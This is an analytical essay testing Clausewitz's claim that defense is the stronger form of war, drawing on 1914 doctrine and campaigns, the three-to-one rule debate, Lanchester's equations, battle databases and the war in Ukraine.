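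General Friedrich von Bernhardi limited Clausewitz's claim to tactics. He granted that "the defense as a form of fighting is stronger than the attack", but held that attack was far superior in the conduct of a war as a whole. His main reason was that large armies are hard to move, so a defender needs a long time to respond to an attack. He was partly right, because an attacker knows where he is going and can start first. But the attacker's troops are just as hard to move, and once they cross the border they have to repair the railways as they go, while the defender's railways still work. Bassford takes nearly the opposite view to Bernhardi, finding the strength of defense in strategy and politics rather than tactics.

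Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff from 1891 to 1906, left aside the doctrine that defense is the stronger form of war. He wrote the foreword to the 1905 German edition of *On War*. According to Strachan's summary in *Clausewitz and the First World War* (2011), Schlieffen's two main lessons from the book were that the overriding aim in war is to destroy the enemy's forces and that a soldier should judge each war by its own character. Elsewhere, Schlieffen wrote that attack is the best defense.

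Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college and commanded the Allied armies in 1918, drew on other parts of *On War*, those on morale and superior numbers. He also argued that "any improvement of firearms is ultimately bound to add strength to the offensive," and tried to prove it with arithmetic. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and the difference grows to 10,000 if everyone fires ten times a minute.

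The arithmetic is correct, but the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, as they did before. Foch also left out the ground between the two lines. Suppose the attackers must cross 600 meters of open field at 100 meters a minute, and one defensive shot in a hundred hits someone. If *N* is the number of defenders, *r* their shots per minute, *T* the minutes the crossing takes and *h* the share of shots that hit, the attackers lose

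*N* × *r* × *T* × *h*

men on the way. At one shot a minute that is 1,000 × 1 × 6 × 0.01 = 60 men, or 3% of the force. At ten shots a minute it is 600, or 30%. If the new rifles also hit at three times the distance, the crossing under fire takes 18 minutes and costs 1,800 men out of 2,000. The attackers' own faster fire does much less to help them, because they can't shoot well while running and their targets are lying behind cover. The estimate is crude, since it ignores artillery and assumes that no defender is hit or loses his nerve, but it shows why faster fire hurts the side that has to move.

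Even if Foch had been right, he would not have refuted Clausewitz, because Clausewitz compared attack and defense with equal means and Foch gave his attackers a two-to-one advantage.

Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, head of operations on the French general staff, went furthest in favoring the attack. In two lectures of 1911, he taught that an attacker who presses hard enough forces his enemy to parry, and so needs few precautions of his own. He said that imprudence is the best security in the attack. Grandmaison rejected Clausewitz's conclusion without answering his reasons, because he assumed that the defender would be too shaken to use the ground or his reserves.

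Maude's argument was more technical than any of these. He argued that guns now had enough range for a commander to concentrate their fire by surprise on any point he chose, almost regardless of the terrain. Their killing power was also twenty times what it had been in Napoleon's day. The defender would therefore lose much of the advantage that Clausewitz credited to terrain. The bombardments of 1916 showed that Maude was right about the guns. But defenders could dig deep shelters and had long-range guns of their own, and the attacking infantry had to cross open ground under fire from those guns.

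### August and September 1914

Within three weeks of the outbreak of war, Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary had all launched major attacks. The casualty figures below are rounded and include prisoners. Historians' estimates differ, especially for the Eastern Front.

| Campaign | Who attacked | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia, August | Austria-Hungary | Austria-Hungary more than 20,000; Serbia about 16,000 |
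| Western Front, August | Germany through Belgium, France in Lorraine and the Ardennes | France more than 200,000; Germany well over 100,000 |
| Tannenberg, late August | Russia invaded, Germany counterattacked | Russia about 120,000; Germany about 13,000 |
| Galicia, August and September | Austria-Hungary and Russia | Austria-Hungary about 400,000; Russia about 250,000 |
| The Marne, September | Germany invaded, France and Britain counterattacked | France and Britain about 87,000; Germany about 68,000 |

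In Lorraine, the French offensive failed, and so did the German one that followed. The French advanced on 14 August. The Germans waited for them in prepared positions near Morhange, then counterattacked six days later and drove them out. Foch commanded a corps in that defeat. The Germans then followed the French to the heights around Nancy and attacked them there, but that attack also failed.

In the Ardennes on 22 August 1914, French columns met German troops in thick fog and attacked without waiting for their artillery. By the usual estimate, about 27,000 French soldiers died that day, most of them there. Both armies were advancing when they met, so the battle is an imperfect test of attack against defense. But in many places the Germans dug in or took cover at once, while French officers ordered bayonet charges.

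Joffre stayed calm after losing these battles. Over the next two weeks his armies retreated toward the Marne while he moved troops by rail from Lorraine to Paris, where he formed a new army on the German flank. The German right wing grew weaker as it advanced. Its men had marched more than 400 kilometers, and it had left troops behind to watch Antwerp and besiege Maubeuge. The younger Moltke had also sent two corps to East Prussia, where they arrived too late for the battle there.

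At the start of September the German First Army turned east of Paris and exposed its flank. The new French army attacked it on the 5th, and the rest of Joffre's line turned around and attacked the next day. When the First Army wheeled to face the attack on its flank, a gap of about 40 kilometers opened between it and the neighboring German army, and British and French troops marched in. The Germans began to retreat on 9 September and stopped behind the river Aisne.

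By Clausewitz's test, the Marne was a defense followed by a counterstroke. The French let the invader come deep into the country, gained strength as he weakened, and hit back when he was overextended. Joffre hadn't planned it this way, since he had begun with an attack in which he lost much of his army. The French lost more men than the Germans in the counterstroke, as one would expect of troops who had to leave their cover, and it succeeded partly because of German mistakes.

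Tannenberg fits the same pattern. A German army defending East Prussia faced two Russian armies that were too far apart to help each other. It left a thin screen in front of one, moved most of its troops by rail and road against the other, and surrounded it. Strachan notes that both battles seemed at the time to vindicate Napoleon's methods over Clausewitz's, because the armies had maneuvered separately and converged on the enemy. Clausewitz preferred to concentrate before a battle, so the two battles did count against him on that question, even though both winners had first let the enemy invade.

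### Why the generals preferred attack

Van Evera traces the cult of the offensive largely to armies, which benefit when the public thinks conquest is easy. A country that expects quick, decisive wars will pay for large forces and let generals plan in secret. Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), makes a related argument but also explains each country separately. Officers like attacking because it lets them follow their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's. French officers had a further motive. After the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted an innocent Jewish officer of treason, republican politicians wanted shorter service and more reliance on reservists. Reservists could hold a trench, but generals claimed that only long-serving soldiers could carry out an attack, so a doctrine of attack protected the professional army. In Germany, Snyder thinks, planners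 who needed a quick victory in the west persuaded themselves that one was possible. Rival groups in the Russian command each wanted an offensive on a different front, and Russia undertook both with too few troops.

Scott Sagan objected in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the powers also had sound strategic reasons to attack. If France had stayed behind its fortresses, Germany could have turned most of its army against Russia, so each ally had to threaten Germany to protect the other. This explains why France and Russia wanted to attack early and at the same time, but not why French infantry attacked without artillery support.

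Howard (1984), in *Men against Fire*, best explains why officers still believed in the attack. They knew what modern fire could do, but thought that troops with enough determination could get through if their commanders accepted the losses. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 seemed to prove this. Japan suffered almost 60,000 casualties in the siege of Port Arthur, where its infantry stormed trenches, wire and machine guns, but it won the war. European observers saw the slaughter that pessimists had predicted, and concluded that an army had to be willing to suffer it. Strachan adds that generals stressed morale partly because they worried that conscripts from the cities, some of them socialists, would not stand up to a modern battlefield.

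Other historians think the planners were better informed than the word "cult" suggests. FPRI's *After Clausewitz*, a review of a book by Antulio Echevarria, reports his finding that Goltz, Schlieffen and other theorists understood the new weapons well and looked for ways to make movement possible again. *The New History of World War I* (Lieber 2007) goes further and denies that German leaders misjudged modern war or had a bold plan for quick victory.

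Echevarria's view is compatible with Howard's, because an officer can understand machine guns and still overrate what courage will do against them. Lieber's is harder to reconcile with Van Evera's, because if German leaders expected a long and terrible war, they must have attacked for some reason other than a belief that attack was easy. The German army's performance gives Lieber some support, since its troops used heavy artillery and entrenchments better than the French did in August 1914. But the German plan still required the right wing to defeat France in about six weeks, and German leaders had no good alternative ready when it failed.

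### How much they misread

Schlieffen admired Clausewitz as a philosopher of attack, and could find plenty in his writing to support that view. As Strachan says, Clausewitz wrote about fighting in direct and bloody terms and put it at the center of war. He also wanted defenders to strike back as soon as they were strong enough.

Clausewitz even gives an argument for striking first from weakness. In Book VIII, Chapter 5, he imagines a small state that is in conflict with a much stronger one and expects its own position to get worse every year. If war is unavoidable, the small state should attack while it still can. German leaders reasoned like this in 1914. That spring the younger Moltke told Jagow that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years, after which Germany could no longer cope. But Clausewitz says in the same passage that attacking brings such a state no advantage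 in itself and will probably make its inferiority worse. His case for attacking depends on the weaker side's prospects getting worse and on war being inevitable, which generals are prone to assume. It does not depend on any strength in attack. In his introduction, Maude quoted Goltz's remark that a statesman who sees war coming and hesitates to strike first is "guilty of a crime against his country".

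Clausewitz's readers went wrong mainly by overlooking parts of his work. He had written that a well-prepared and well-defended entrenchment "must generally be considered an impregnable point". He had considered lines that an attacker can't go around because they run from sea to sea or from one neutral country to another. He had also observed that France and Russia could only attack Germany from opposite sides and could never unite their forces, which gave Germany the advantage of interior lines. An officer who took these passages seriously would have had a better idea of the Western Front than one who learned from Schlieffen's foreword.

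They also dropped his distinction between wars of overthrow and wars for limited aims. Goltz was sure that any war between two great powers would be a fight for mutual destruction, so he thought the only useful instruction political leaders could give a general was to defeat the enemy completely. *War Without Policy*, a thesis on the German army between 1866 and 1914, concludes that the army rejected Clausewitz more than it misread him. This fits Goltz, who stated his disagreements, better than Schlieffen, who recommended *On War* to his officers in good faith.

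Strachan and Herberg-Rothe (2007), in *Clausewitz in the Twenty-First Century*, observe that each generation reads *On War* in the light of its own understanding of war. Trench warfare quickly changed that understanding. In 1915 Captain Arthur Schurig published a pocket selection of Clausewitz for German readers and told them to pay attention to Book VI, on defense. By November 1916, writing on the Somme, he worried that defending helped Britain, because a long war favored the richer side. He still held that defense was the stronger form of war and that Germany had to use it only as a preliminary to attack. In Britain, Major-General T. D. Pilcher, who had led a division, published *War according to Clausewitz* in March 1918, which covered Books I to IV and left out Book VI.

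### Liddell Hart's charge

Basil Liddell Hart, a British trench veteran who became a popular military writer, blamed Clausewitz for the slaughter of the First World War. In his 1931 biography of Foch he wrote that Clausewitz had proclaimed "the unique value of the offensive carried out with unlimited violence". He thought Foch and Schlieffen had absorbed this message and that the British had picked it up from the continent. Engelsberg Ideas' *Basil Liddell Hart and the Art of Peace* describes how, in *The Ghost of Napoleon* (1933), he traced Foch's belief that strategy exists only to bring about victory in battle to Clausewitz's attempt to explain Napoleon's success.

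The phrase about the offensive is wrong as a summary of *On War*, because Clausewitz argued at length for the opposite, but it is more justified as a criticism of his influence. He did teach that destroying the enemy's army should usually come first, and generals who wanted a decisive battle regardless of losses could cite him. Liddell Hart also knew that Clausewitz's disciples had missed qualifications in the text, and he blamed Clausewitz for writing too abstractly for ordinary soldiers to follow.

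Few generals can have learned to favor attack from a book that calls it the weaker form of war. Bassford (1994) points out in *The Reception of Clausewitz in Britain and America* that many ideas attributed to Clausewitz reached English-speaking soldiers by other routes. French officers had their own traditions and the example of Napoleon to draw on. British propagandists, who had every reason to look for a sinister Prussian philosopher of war, chose Bernhardi rather than Clausewitz. Strachan found no mention of Clausewitz in the 86 pamphlets on the war that Oxford's historians produced in 1914 and early 1915.

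Howard offers a broader defense. Governments were fighting over the survival of Austria-Hungary and the domination of Europe, and he doubts that any military skill could have settled such questions with fewer losses. On this view, the war was so destructive because of what the states wanted and how many men they could field, regardless of what their generals had read. This is persuasive about the length of the war, but it doesn't excuse the French attacks of August 1914, which used up trained men France needed a month later and which Clausewitz's doctrine would have discouraged.

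By the 1930s Liddell Hart was arguing that defense had become much the stronger form in modern war. This was a version of Clausewitz's least popular idea, though Liddell Hart had spent years attacking Clausewitz as a prophet of the offensive. Luvaas's *Liddell Hart and the Mearsheimer Critique* reviews the political scientist John Mearsheimer's account of what followed. Liddell Hart had urged a defensive strategy on Britain, and his reputation collapsed when German tanks broke through in 1940. Mearsheimer accuses him of later rewriting the record to hide how wrong he had been.

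## The three-to-one rule and the evidence from battles

Soldiers since Clausewitz have often used a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. Clausewitz never put a number on the strength of defense, but the rule, if it held, would confirm his claim and measure the defender's advantage. People have used the rule in several contradictory senses, and most of them fit the records of past battles badly.

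### One rule, several meanings

Officers usually cite the rule as a safety margin, meaning that nobody should count on winning an attack with less than a three-to-one advantage. The US Army has also taught that a defender has about a 50-50 chance of beating an attacker three times as strong. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that continues Trevor Dupuy's work and keeps databases of past battles, traces this claim to an Army student text of July 1991. A 2014 field manual put the defender's chance at over 50%. If attackers with a three-to-one advantage nearly always win, the safety margin is sensible advice, but the claim about even chances is badly wrong.

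The 1991 text used the ratio only to decide where units should start, for example with one battalion facing an enemy regiment. Commanders could send reinforcements later. A table the Army drafted in 2019 lists 3 to 1 for a prepared attack but only 1 to 1 for a counterattack. The lower figure fits Clausewitz's view that an attacker who has just advanced is badly placed to defend himself.

Other versions of the rule concern losses. Suppose 3,000 attackers fight 1,000 defenders, who lose 100 men. Under a 1958 US Army manual, the attackers should lose about 33. Under a 1967 rule for armored units, they should lose 100. RAND, an American research organization, assumed in a 1992 report that both sides lose the same percentage when the defender has prepared his position, so the attackers should lose 300. The Dupuy Institute compared all three with 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements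 from 1904 to 1991, and found no clear pattern that supported any of them.

The force ratio also depends on where it is measured. Suppose a defender spreads 100 battalions evenly over ten sectors, and the attacker has 150. The attacker can match the defender with 10 battalions in each of nine sectors and send the other 60 against the tenth, where he has a six-to-one advantage, though his advantage in the whole theater is only 1.5 to 1. Whether he breaks through depends on how quickly the defender can move reserves, which is why Clausewitz disliked thin chains of posts.

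Nobody seems to know where the rule began. The Dupuy Institute thinks it may go back to the American Civil War. By April 1914, British planners were applying it to a possible invasion of Britain, as Kupchan (1989) notes in *Setting Conventional Force Requirements*.

### The debate over NATO

Scholars argued about the rule most seriously in 1988 and 1989, over how to judge NATO's chances of stopping a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons. John Mearsheimer thought NATO's chances were good, because the Soviet Union and its allies would need about a three-to-one advantage at the points where they tried to break through. By one estimate that Kupchan cites, the Soviet side would have the equivalent of 81 armored divisions in central Europe after 100 days of mobilization and NATO would have 46, a ratio of about 1.8 to one.

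The policy analyst Joshua Epstein rejected the rule, although he thought NATO could defend itself. He listed nine battles in which, he argued, the attacker had broken through with less than a three-to-one advantage. Mearsheimer replied that Epstein had some of the numbers wrong and had ignored surprise and the quality of the troops. When Mearsheimer adjusted the ratios with a formula of Dupuy's, seven of the nine rose above three to one and the other two came close. Epstein answered that Mearsheimer had never explained how to measure strength, whether to count reserves, or how to define a breakthrough battle.

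Another problem with Mearsheimer's adjustment is that Dupuy's formula already increases a defender's strength to allow for terrain and fortifications. After that increase, the two sides should have about even chances at one to one, so still requiring three to one counts the strength of defense twice.

According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), Dupuy defended his research and criticized Mearsheimer's use of it, after which the journal's editors ended the discussion. Dupuy found no historical support for the three-to-one rule, but he agreed with Clausewitz that defense is stronger. He estimated that position multiplies a defender's strength by at least 1.3, and sometimes by more than 3, depending on the ground and the time available to prepare. By that estimate, an attacker needs about three to one against troops who are well dug in on good ground, but much less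 against troops who have just arrived.

Kupchan thinks Mearsheimer showed that the nine battles don't clearly refute the rule but didn't show how anyone could test it. A database of about 600 battles couldn't settle the matter either, because it mixed breakthrough battles with other kinds and didn't account for troop quality. Kupchan is equally skeptical of Epstein's alternative, a set of equations in which the defender gives ground when his daily losses pass a threshold. Lowering that threshold from 5% to 3% moved the front by as much as 300 kilometers. Kupchan sees one benefit in this uncertainty, since an attacker who can't calculate his chances has a reason to hesitate.

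### Lanchester's equations

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations during the First World War that make it possible to work out what a three-to-one rule implies about individual soldiers. Let *A* be the number of attackers and *D* the number of defenders. Each attacker puts *α* defenders out of action per hour, and each defender puts *δ* attackers out of action. If everyone aims at a live enemy, then

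d*A*/d*t* = −*δD*

d*D*/d*t* = −*αA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

*α*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *δ*(*D*₀² − *D*²)

where *A*₀ and *D*₀ are the numbers at the start. The sides are evenly matched if both would reach zero together, which happens when

*δ*/*α* = (*A*₀/*D*₀)²

Under Lanchester's square law, if an attacker needs three times as many men for an even fight, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker. The numerical advantage is squared because the larger side has more men shooting and also more men whom the enemy must shoot to defeat it. If everyone were equally effective, 3,000 attackers would wipe out 1,000 defenders and lose only 172 men.

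Lanchester also considered unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling an area. A shell does more damage where more men are standing, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

d*A*/d*t* = −*δAD*

d*D*/d*t* = −*αAD*

The fight is now even when *δ*/*α* = *A*₀/*D*₀, so under this linear law each defender has to be only three times as effective. The nine and the three are different quantities, because in the second pair of equations *α* and *δ* stand for the fraction of the enemy's force that one man puts out of action per hour.

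Nine times is a lot to expect from a trench. But attackers have other handicaps, and Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, work out how much three of them matter. The attackers may waste fire on dead or imaginary targets, the ground may let only part of their force fight at once, and they may give up before they have lost everyone. If the weapons are equally good and the defenders have none of these handicaps, the fight is even when

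(*A*₀/*D*₀)² = 2 / [*σ*(2*μ* − *μ*² − *β*²)]

Here *μ* is the share of attackers who can fight at once, *β* is the share left when they withdraw, and *σ* is the number of defenders divided by the number of places where the attackers think a defender might be.

Attackers whose only disadvantage is trouble telling live defenders from dead ones (*μ* = 1, *β* = 0, *σ* = 1) need to outnumber them by about 1.4 to 1. If only a third of the attackers can fight at once and they withdraw after losing three-quarters of their force, they need 2 to 1. If the defenders' cover and decoys also give the attackers about 2.2 places to shoot at for every real defender, they need 3 to 1. So the rule can hold even if a defender is no better a shot than an attacker. The conditions for this are much like the ones Clausewitz described, with the attacker coming up a visible road toward an enemy he can't see.

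Something similar happened to an Israeli tank battalion in Lebanon in 1982. About 30 tanks were moving in single file toward the village of Ein-A-Tinna when the first came around a sharp bend and met fire from about six Syrian tanks. The Syrians hit the first three tanks one after another, and the Israeli commander pulled back. His force outnumbered the Syrians five to one in the area, but each tank that reached the bend faced about six Syrian tanks alone.

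Lanchester's equations do not include chance, so the side with even a slight advantage always wins. Kress and Talmor (1999) used versions in which chance decides who is hit next. Suppose three attackers face one defender who is nine times as effective as each of them. The chance that he hits the first attacker before being hit is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. He then has a 9/(9 + 2) chance against the next attacker and a 9/(9 + 1) chance against the last, so he wins the fight about 55% of the time. Kress and Talmor found that a three-to-one ratio is reasonable in some situations, but that the attacker needs more or less in others.

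Real battles probably don't follow either of Lanchester's laws. He expected concentrating forces to give a greater advantage with modern weapons than with older ones, but offered no data. The Dupuy Institute found that the relationship between force ratios and losses was much the same after 1904 as before 1900.

### What the battle records show

The Dupuy Institute has also published how often attackers won at different force ratios. This table combines some of its categories. Each entry gives the attackers' share of victories and the number of battles:

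| Attacker's strength divided by defender's | Battles, 1600–1900 | American Civil War | Second World War, division level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 54% of 94 | 14% of 14 | 29% of 59 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 56% of 71 | 36% of 14 | 55% of 128 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 63% of 38 | 25% of 12 | 61% of 117 |
| 2 to 3 | 52% of 23 | 50% of 6 | 77% of 92 |
| 3 or more | 71% of 17 | 100% of 3 | 78% of 161 |

The first column includes the 49 Civil War battles, and the last covers the 557 engagements, out of 576, for which the Institute lists a result by force ratio.

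No column in the table supports the claim that a defender outnumbered three to one has an even chance of winning. The table better supports treating three to one as a safety margin for the attacker, since attackers with that advantage usually won. In the Second World War, however, attackers did almost as well with a little over two to one.

Clausewitz's claim requires only that attackers must outnumber defenders to have an even chance of winning, and the columns give different results on this point. The Civil War results support him well. Attackers with up to twice the defender's numbers won 8 of 26 battles. With an even chance in each battle, they would have done that badly only about 4% of the time. The Dupuy Institute considers this war an especially good test because the two armies had similar men, weapons and training, and most of their senior officers had gone to the same academy. Still,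 a few generals fought many of these battles, so the results may partly reflect their habits.

Outside the Civil War, attackers who had fewer men than the defender won about 61% of their battles between 1600 and 1900. Taken at face value, this means that attack, not defense, was the stronger form in the period Clausewitz studied.

The Second World War falls in between. Attackers with fewer men usually lost, but those with slightly more men than the defender won more often than not. The success rate near equal numbers also depends on what counts as an attack. When the Institute removed small probing attacks and other limited actions, the attackers' share of victories at ratios between 1 and 1.5 attackers per defender rose from 55% to 63%.

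Draws raise a similar problem, because the tables give only the attackers' victories. Clausewitz would normally credit a draw to the defender, who has kept his ground. But the attackers ended farther forward in two First World War engagements that the Institute codes as draws, the attack on Bazentin Ridge on the Somme and the first landing at the Dardanelles.

Differences in skill can hide the effect of attacking or defending. Around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attackers with 1.2 to 1.9 times the enemy's strength won 94% of the time, while Soviet attackers with a similar advantage won half the time. In France and Germany in 1944, where the Dupuy Institute judges the two sides about equally competent, all five attacks with roughly equal or smaller numbers failed. Attackers with 1.2 to 1.9 times the defender's strength won 79% of 48 engagements, and all 42 attacks at 2.7 to one or more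 succeeded. These results fit Clausewitz's claim, although the defender's advantage was evidently small enough for a moderate superiority to overcome.

Comparing the same two armies in both roles helps separate skill from the strength of defense. If attack and defense were equally strong, the numbers equal and draws impossible, an army that won 70% of its attacks would also win 70% of its defenses, so its enemy would win 30% of its own attacks. The two armies' success rates in attack would add up to 100%, or less if defense were stronger. In the 1943 battles where the attacker had roughly equal or smaller numbers, the Germans won 4 of 5 attacks and the Soviets 3 of 10, which adds up to 110%. This is slight evidence against Clausewitz, but fifteen cases are far too few to settle the question.

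### Biddle on skill

The political scientist Stephen Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), argues that how armies use their forces explains more about battles than numbers or technology do. He describes a "modern system" that armies developed to survive the firepower of the First World War. Attackers spread out, use cover, and advance in small groups while other troops fire at the enemy to suppress them. Defenders also hide, arrange their positions in depth, and keep reserves behind them.

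In two of Biddle's cases, the result was the opposite of what the weapons of the time would suggest. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines in France, although most people think that war's weapons favored defense. The British had put too many troops in their forward positions and had not finished the defenses behind them. In July 1944, when tanks and aircraft supposedly favored attack, the British attacked near Caen with far more of both than the Germans had. They advanced in dense formations against deep German positions, lost several hundred tanks and failed to break through.

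Clausewitz sets skill aside by assuming equal means, so Biddle doesn't contradict him directly. But if a defender gets most of his advantage from depth, concealment and reserves, he has to know how to use them. Biddle's evidence therefore fits the narrower claim that defense is stronger for a side prepared to defend itself.

### Attackers choose their battles

Win rates are a poor measure of the strength of attack because generals decide when to attack. Suppose a general has 100 chances to attack an enemy of equal strength. In 20 of them, better troops or a gap in the enemy's line would give him a 70% chance of winning. In the other 80, his chance would be 30%. If he attacked every time, he would win 38 times out of 100. A sensible general attacks only in the 20 good cases and wins 14 of them. A historian counting these battles would find that attackers won 70% of the time with equal numbers,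 even though defense was the stronger form.

The same choice distorts the effect of numbers, because a general who trusts his troops will attack with fewer of them. In the Arab-Israeli wars between 1956 and 1973, attackers with fewer men than the defender won 13 of 17 engagements, while attackers with three to six times the defender's strength won only 3 of 11. The Dupuy Institute attributes this pattern to the greater skill of the Israelis, who made 16 of the 17 attacks with smaller forces.

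A database of battles also omits attacks that a strong defense deterred. The Lines of Torres Vedras were one of the clearest successes for a prepared position in the Napoleonic Wars, but a database would leave them out because they led to no major battle. It would also list the French success at the Marne in 1914 as a successful attack, although it was a counterattack by the defender.

Selection probably explains much of the attackers' success between 1600 and 1900, but that doesn't prove defense was stronger, because defenders had some choice too. They could often retreat if they expected to lose, and were more likely to do so when they were weak or in a bad position. To correct for both sides' choices, a researcher would need to know which attacks each general considered and rejected, and few generals kept such records.

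### The offense-defense balance

Political scientists have tried to compare attack and defense over whole periods instead of single battles. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states fear each other more when conquest is easy, which makes war more likely. To measure how hard conquest is, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998) as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a state must spend $250 million to overcome $100 million of defenses, the balance is 2.5. They assumed that both sides spend their money as well as they can.

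This is close to Clausewitz's comparison, but it measures means in money. A fortress counts at its price, which avoids the argument about whether it is part of the means. The defender still benefits from hills and distance without paying for them.

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, warns against confusing the offense-defense balance with an attacker's chance of winning. People often say that tanks favored attack in the 1930s, because Germany used them so well. Yet analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought defense had the advantage in central Europe, where both sides had thousands of tanks. A state that learns to use a new weapon before its enemies do becomes more powerful, but it might have defended just as well with that weapon.

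Fearon judges the balance by how wars went. He takes long wars with few decisive battles as a sign that defense was strong, and short, decisive ones as a sign that attack was. He then compares the years before the French Revolution with the century after Napoleon:

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
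| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 39,000 |

On this measure defense was stronger in the earlier period, when armies spent whole campaigns besieging fortresses, yet wars were more frequent and bloodier then. Jervis's theory predicts the opposite. Fearon's explanation is that war is less risky when defense is strong, because a king can fight over a border province without endangering his throne. After Napoleon, a ruler who lost one or two battles might find an enemy army in his capital. Fearon allows that other factors matter more, and some evidence supports Jervis, such as the absence of war between major powers since the invention of nuclear weapons.

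Fearon's argument suggests that selection affects whole wars as well as battles. Great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800, but almost three-quarters in the nineteenth century. Attack may have become stronger, but rulers with more to lose may also have started only the wars they expected to win.

As Clausewitz would have noticed, the length of eighteenth-century wars may have reflected governments' small aims as much as strong defenses, which weakens this measure. The later period also has only four wars between great powers, too few to support a firm conclusion.

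### The war in Ukraine

Many people think Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 vindicated Clausewitz. The Russians expected to take Kyiv within days. North of the city, they outnumbered the Ukrainians by about twelve to one, according to a 2022 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization. They still failed, and withdrew from the area by early April. But in the south, where Ukraine was badly prepared, the Russians crossed from Crimea and took the city of Kherson in about a week.

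Attacks since then have mostly succeeded where the defense was thin. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through a lightly held part of the front near Kharkiv and retook several thousand square kilometers within two weeks. Over the following winter the Russians covered the southern front with minefields, trenches and anti-tank obstacles. When Ukraine attacked there in June 2023, it gained less than 20 kilometers in five months. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops surprised the Russians by crossing into Russia's lightly guarded Kursk region, but by the following spring they had lost nearly all the land they had captured.

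Biddle compared several of these offensives in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). He concluded that, as in earlier wars, their results depended more on how deep and well prepared the defenses were than on new weapons. Both sides had lost tanks at enormous rates, but so had the armies of the Second World War. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of the year.

Since late 2023, Russia has done most of the attacking and has gained ground slowly, with heavy casualties. In 2024 it took about 4,200 square kilometers, less than 1% of Ukraine's area. By Ukraine's count, about 427,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded that year, roughly 100 for every square kilometer, though Ukraine has an interest in a high figure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organization, estimated that from the start of the war to the end of 2025, Russia suffered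 nearly 1.2 million casualties and Ukraine between 500,000 and 600,000. That ratio of roughly two to one doesn't measure the strength of defense alone, because each side attacked at different times and Russia has often been willing to waste its infantry.

By 2025 small drones were causing most of the casualties. Operators can spot and hit vehicles many kilometers behind the front, so an attacker who masses troops to gain a three-to-one advantage gives the defender a better target. Russian infantry therefore often advance in groups of two or three and slip between Ukrainian positions. Drones also attack the men who bring food and ammunition to those positions. On the whole, drones have probably helped the defender, who can stay under cover, but they have made it much harder for him to hide his reserves.

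Smith, writing in 2023, calls the course of a war like the one in Ukraine "evidence, perhaps, but not proof" of a theory. He points out that with better Russian planning and a less popular Ukrainian president, Ukraine might have collapsed under the first attack. People would then have cited it as an example of how quickly an attacker can win. The war also combines almost every strength that Clausewitz attributed to defense, including a determined population and foreign governments that send weapons and money, so its outcome can't show how much each one contributed.

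### Which of his reasons battles can test

Battle records are best suited to testing Clausewitz's argument about ground and prepared positions, because a defender uses these during the battle itself. A researcher can compare attacks by similar armies at the same force ratio against troops in prepared positions and troops in the open. The results from 1944 and Dupuy's estimates both suggest that the defender has a real advantage, which varies a great deal with preparation.

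Time and the weakening of an advancing army mostly take effect before a battle, by changing how many men each side brings to it. In the last months of 1810, for example, Wellington's army came to outnumber Masséna's. If Wellington had attacked in December and won, researchers using a battle database would have attributed his victory partly to superior numbers, although he had gained that advantage by waiting. Adjusting for the force ratio removes the effect Clausewitz wanted to explain. To test these two reasons, researchers would have to track both armies' strength through many campaigns, including those in which the invader gave up without a battle.

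Popular resistance and allies often matter most after the defender has lost a battle. Prussia lost at Jena in 1806 and was on the winning side in 1814, but a table of battles would record Jena only as a French victory. Historians can study such recoveries only by comparing whole wars, which are far fewer than battles and differ from one another in many more ways.

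## Attackers who want destruction, not conquest

The attackers in the battle records nearly all wanted ground, and so does the attacker in Clausewitz's theory. Clausewitz argues in Book VI that war really begins with the defender, because the attacker wants possession and would be content to get it without a fight. He jokes that a conqueror is always a lover of peace, as Napoleon claimed to be. In Book VII he says the object of an attack is territory, whether a whole country or a single fortress, and that destroying the enemy's army is a means of getting it.

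In Book I, Clausewitz lists ways to make a war drain more of the enemy's strength, and one is to lay waste land the attacker doesn't mean to keep. But an army that burned a province had to march there and feed itself, and its government still wanted the enemy to concede something. An attacker who wants only destruction has succeeded once the people are dead or the city is gone, and the defender can't reverse that with a counterstroke the way he can retake an occupied province.

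### Which causes of decline disappear

Most of the seven causes Clausewitz gives for an attacker's decline come from staying in the enemy's country. An attacker who occupies nothing needs no garrisons, has no conquered land behind him to guard, and can ignore a fortress instead of blockading it.

Distance still matters, but less. A bomber that flies farther carries fewer bombs, but it doesn't need a road through hostile country. Losses in action still weaken any attacker who has to strike again. Sickness and exhaustion, which cost Napoleon more men in Russia than battle did, do much less harm to a force that returns to its own bases. The political causes, a public that relaxes after a victory and allies who leave, can weaken a bombing campaign that lasts for years, but they develop too slowly to affect an attack that is over in an afternoon. How much of the decline in the attacker's strength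 remains therefore depends mainly on whether the attacker can do the damage in one blow.

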